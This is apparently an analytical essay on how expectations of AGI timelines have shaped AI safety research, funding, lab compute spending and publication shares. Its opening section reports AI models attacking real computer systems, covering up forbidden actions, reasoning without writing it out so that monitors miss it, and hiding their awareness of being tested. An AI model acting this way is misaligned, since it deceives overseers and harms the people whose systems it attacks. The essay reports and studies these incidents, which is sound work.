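Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar long-term aim, to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a substantial shift over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives several reasons:

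- Present safety work needs interpretability. Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect alignment.
- Monitoring that relies on models' written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
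- AI systems have caused real incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.
- A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language looks more tractable.

Anthropic had published one such translation method in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was processing. During the audit of Claude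 Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and Nanda's team had learned little about sparse autoencoders from much the same measure. A description could sound convincing and still be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

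The period of 6 to 18 months is an estimate of when the research should become useful, not of when AGI will arrive. Lindsey's reasons would hold even for someone who expected AGI in 2060, because models that hide their reasoning and break into computers already exist.

### Fundamental science or smaller gains

One researcher who read the DeepMind team's announcement objected to the reasoning behind it. The researcher argued that people who ask which work will have the most impact, or pay off within ten years, may steer themselves away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had thought of them. The researcher also worried that much of the safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment and that newcomers would never learn what a real attempt looked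 like, but later said the harshest criticism was aimed at other parts of the field.

Others replied that many people don't believe everyone will die unless researchers first understand intelligence from the ground up. They argued that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if it never "solves" alignment. Another participant added that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

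Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for open-ended research, because people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded and forget the rest. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They argue only that too many interpretability researchers prefer it because they enjoy it most. In 2025 only a minority of researchers took the practical approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on it, while Wiblin puts the number of people in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds.

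An example shows when timelines would settle the dispute. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and incremental work would remove a quarter of it, leaving 15 percent. A fundamental project would remove all of the risk if it succeeded in time, so it needs a 25 percent chance of success to do as well. If its chance is 40 percent with twenty years to go but 5 percent with five, someone with long timelines should choose the fundamental project and someone with short timelines should choose incremental work, as in the earlier models of slow projects.

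But the comparison also depends on whether incremental methods would keep working on much more capable systems, which Yudkowsky doubted in his 2013 discussion with Amodei. If he is right and incremental work would remove none of the risk, even a fundamental project with a 5 percent chance of success is better, whatever the date. Much of the disagreement there was about this question, not timelines.

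There is also new evidence that the team may have given up on the ambitious goal too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the results that led them to sparse autoencoders. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Many concluded that networks with too few neurons represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata mainly blames the network's design and weak research tools. With later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

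Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and their activity predicted. If this holds up, sparse autoencoders were a poor method for reaching an achievable goal. Explaining why an agent covered up a forbidden action after hours of work would still take much more than understanding single neurons. Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments at scale, which would make rapid AI progress a reason to return to fundamental research.

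### Short timelines, failed methods or new needs

The order of events suggests that failed methods changed Google DeepMind's plans more than timelines did. The team cut back on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, citing their poor test results, and published its argument about AGI dates nine months later. It may have had short timelines all along, but it still spent most of 2024 on autoencoders and dropped them only for uses where simpler tools had done better. Anthropic also kept them, and in June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new version.

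New practical needs explain more of the change at Anthropic than shorter AGI timelines do. Its team is investigating incidents that had not happened when it began its long-term programme, and its monitors address a weakness that has grown as models have improved. Rapid progress probably contributed to both these needs and the shorter timelines, so the two could appear together even if neither caused the other. At MIRI, by contrast, leaders explicitly cited the expected arrival of AGI when they gave up their slow theoretical project in 2020.

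These are the teams' own accounts, and both teams work for companies that benefit from research they can use. Nanda and colleagues deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and point out that people outside AI companies had recommended a similar approach. That makes commercial pressure a less likely explanation for the change, but doesn't rule it out.

Apollo Research moved away from immediate problems, so rapid progress and short timelines did not push every safety organisation towards them. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) made tests of current models the organisation's second priority, because those tests can't show what the next generation will do. Its main work is now to learn whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, for example by studying the effects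 of training on longer tasks.

Leo Gao of OpenAI is another exception. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* names him as a defender of ambitious interpretability, which seeks a full understanding of neural networks from the bottom up. Someone who fears that little time is left for slow research can change the research or try to gain more time, and Gao asked for more time by signing the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development.

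## Money, computing power and publications

Money and computer chips are scarce, so how people use them is better evidence of what they believe about AGI than signing a letter or announcing a research plan, which may require little sacrifice. This evidence is still imperfect, because people with quite different forecasts could have good reasons to spend in the same way.

### Grants for AI safety

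The first large grant programme for AI safety followed the open letter of 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 research teams, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also contributed. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, made risks from advanced AI a priority and put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He evidently thought a 10 percent chance was enough to justify the decision, so it did not depend on his expecting AGI soon.

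In 2017 the foundation awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. A reader commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 job advertisement by the foundation's staff, thought the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

The foundation spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Its own figures for later years, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, are much larger:

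| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of these two programmes gives two main reasons for the urgency. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The programme head's own timelines have also shortened, largely because of progress in AI, coding agents and the revenue of AI companies. Second, new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and grow before they can use the extra money well. The second reason would hold even if AGI were twenty years away, and the programme head considers most of the work "worth doing even under long timelines".

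Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the foundation's total giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025, while grants for AI safety and for biosecurity both more than doubled. The foundation was therefore shifting its priorities as well as giving more. Shorter AI timelines could explain both increases, because AI may help people make biological weapons. But a funder that had more money and considered both fields neglected might have done the same.

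Timelines seem to have had a clearer effect on how the foundation gives. It set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams prepare for a range of dates. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

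The foundation's staff wrote in a job advertisement that, as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into finding founders for organisations they thought the field lacked, and closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. This is fairly good evidence that timelines affected a decision, because the foundation gave up the open call and its staff explained why soon afterwards. However, the staff also had a reason to emphasise urgency, since it helps to attract applicants.

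According to the advertisement, each time the foundation fails to hire a grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. A staff member replied that such organisations may want a wider range of donors, or may have good uses for the money that still fall short of the foundation's standard. Cook and Corlouer's model, which recommends faster spending when timelines are short, includes no limit on how quickly staff can choose grants. Slow spending may reflect a shortage of staff rather than long timelines.

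Other funders are also giving more. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although they count some money twice. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can afford to give more as OpenAI becomes more valuable, whenever it expects AGI to arrive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, plans to give $20–40 million in 2026, about the same as in 2025. Tallinn is worried enough about AI to want speed limits and off-switches for it, so a funder can be very worried without giving more each year.

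### What companies plan to spend

For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital projects, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

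By late October 2026 these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg calculation that The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. A 30-year lease looks more like a bet on lasting demand than on a singularity in 2028.

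Beliefs about AGI inside the frontier labs can directly explain only part of the demand for AI computing power so far, because other companies use much of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All the leading labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half, though Epoch thinks their share may grow a great deal within a few years.

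### The cost of being a year wrong

Data centres take a year or two to build, so a frontier lab has to order computing power that far in advance. It therefore has to guess how capable AI will be by then and how much customers will pay for it. In December 2025, Dario Amodei called this a "real dilemma" and suggested that some companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

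Amodei gave a numerical example in a February 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could plan for this by ordering $1 trillion of computing power a year. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. The company would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

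Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's timelines. Amodei thinks there is about an even chance that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within one to three years. He replied that he is less sure how soon such AI would bring in trillions of dollars. It might take another year or two, and he could imagine it taking five. Companies would still have to manufacture new drugs and get them approved, for example, and polio still exists decades after the invention of a vaccine.

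Patel objected that the same purchases would suit someone who thought trillions in value were ten years away. Amodei rejects that forecast and finds it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions before 2030. His position is consistent, but his timelines are hard to test against his spending, because almost any purchase would fit a short wait for the technology followed by a long enough wait for the revenue.

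An example with invented numbers shows how the date when a lab expects very capable AI affects how much computing power it orders. The lab has $60 billion in cash and is ordering for 2028. A small order costs $40 billion a year and a large one costs $120 billion. Before very capable AI arrives, customers will pay the lab $40 billion a year with either order. Afterwards, they will pay twice what its computing power costs. The table gives the lab's result for 2028.

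| | AI arrives at the start of 2028 | AI arrives a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | $40 billion profit | breaks even |
| Large order | $120 billion profit | $80 billion loss |

If the lab places the large order and AI arrives a year late, the loss exceeds its cash and it goes bankrupt just before the AI would have become profitable. If AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time, the expected profit is $60 billion for the large order (0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 80) and $28 billion for the small one (0.7 × 40). The large order is $32 billion better for that year, but it carries a 30 percent chance of losing all later profits, so it is the worse choice if those profits are worth more than about $107 billion. If the chance of arriving on time is 90 percent, that threshold rises to $640 billion.

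So two labs with the same most likely date can place very different orders because one is more confident than the other. Wealth can also make orders differ. A lab with $100 billion in cash would survive the bad year, so it should choose the large order at either probability.

Inferring a lab's timelines from its purchases is therefore risky. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* reports that Anthropic planned at least ten gigawatts of capacity over several years, while OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025 alone. OpenAI's leaders may expect AGI sooner, but they may also be more confident about revenue or more willing to risk bankruptcy. Amodei told Patel that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", though he was criticising competitors.

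Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of this even if customers make little use of its models, and many customers can leave with little or no notice.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.4-fold in a year, less than the fivefold growth that Amodei said would ruin a company that had bought enough computing power for tenfold growth. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, but the quarter shows why even someone with short timelines might hold back on buying computing power.

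### How much research goes to safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety, so estimates of its share of research depend on what is counted. Using its own definition, the Observatory found that safety made up 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024).

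In a more recent count, safety's share of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers more papers, including those at three ethics conferences, and gives a rise from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

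The share of papers on AI safety at the three main conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. Many people expected AGI sooner after ChatGPT came out, but most of the new work doesn't depend on expecting a singularity. Interpretability, alignment training, resistance to adversarial inputs and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for almost three-quarters of all safety papers since 2019. A company selling an ordinary chatbot needs most of this research too. Papers on scheming, deception and the control of untrusted AI make up less than 2 percent, although researchers often publish such work outside conferences.

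The growth also came mostly from people outside the organisations founded to reduce AI risk. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. In the broader count in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, two universities, Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024.

These counts offer another test of the claim that concern about superintelligence crowds out work on present harms. In *Whose Safety?*, ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total while safety research grew, so that growth did not reduce the share that went to ethics. Even so, research on racial harm remained rare at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, where only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focused on race.

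Conference papers reveal little about how frontier labs use their resources. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

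Six percent of a frontier lab's budget can still be a large sum. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. If safety's share was 6 percent then, as it was in July, safety work received about $580 million in those six months, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared labs' publications by using a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Titles are weak evidence of how much work went into the research, and Anthropic may simply have had more products to write about. Longer timelines probably don't explain the decline at Anthropic, because its leaders had not come to expect AGI much later.

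Commercial interests can also influence which safety problems companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that business incentives increasingly shape companies' research priorities. Only 4 percent of the company papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. The academic share was only slightly higher, at 6 percent, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

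### AGI as a sales pitch

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued that predictions of imminent AGI serve the companies that make them. It said such predictions attract investors and justify more spending on data and computing power, which a few companies already control. They also make AGI look inevitable, since another company will supposedly build it if the first one doesn't, and this gives governments an excuse to do little about the effects of present AI. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

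AI Now compares the present boom with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars. Its supporters promised new military abilities and feared Japanese competition, but the initiative failed even by its own standards. The comparison shows that bold promises about AI can raise money long before anyone can keep them, even when they don't include a singularity.

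Anthropic's share filing is a more recent document, written to raise money. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. His reading supports AI Now's claim that predictions of extraordinary AI are part of the appeal to investors.

The filing gives less support to the claim about warnings of extinction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. If fear of extinction were mainly a way to attract investors, one would expect Anthropic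 to emphasize it more in the filing.

Several founders held these beliefs before they could make much money from them, which is the best evidence against a purely financial explanation. Shane Legg expected AGI years before he cofounded DeepMind. In December 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without a product, it wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, a statement AI Now itself quotes. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, Amodei's basic view of scaling has not changed since 2017, four years before he cofounded Anthropic.

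These dates show that the founders did not invent their beliefs to sell shares in 2026, but AI Now could still be right about why the beliefs spread. Suppose ten of a hundred founders sincerely expect AGI within a few years, and investors back only those ten because they promise the largest returns. Every well-funded founder would then be sincere, even though investors chose which beliefs to fund in the hope of profit. Sincere founders can also come under pressure as their companies grow. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth about $1 trillion, is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

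The accusation that AGI predictions deflect regulation fits some companies and periods better than others. By November 2026, Amodei and Altman were both asking for binding limits on frontier AI. This makes it less likely that they predict AGI to avoid all regulation, but they could still want rules that suit them.

### Spending that profit does not explain

Expected profit can explain much of the companies' spending, even if nobody involved believes in a singularity or pretends to. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. A company growing that fast needs more computing power, whatever its leaders think about AGI.

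Anthropic's suppliers have little need to believe in AGI. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which can profit from building data centres for it as long as it pays its bills. One lab's belief in rapid progress could therefore lead companies that don't share that belief to build more data centres.

How a lab divides its computing power is more revealing than how much it buys. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. This fits a belief that much better models are coming soon, but it also fits ordinary competition, because a lab that stopped developing new models would quickly lose its customers to rivals.

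Amodei told Patel that when demand is higher than a lab expected, customers get more of the computing power and research gets less. A lab whose leaders expected an intelligence explosion within months would have a reason to favor research instead. Amodei argues that a lab without revenue could not raise money for the next year's computing power, but this matters less to a lab that expects the explosion before it needs the money. Turning away profitable customers to free chips for automated AI research would be stronger evidence that a lab believes in an intelligence explosion than the amount of computing power it orders.
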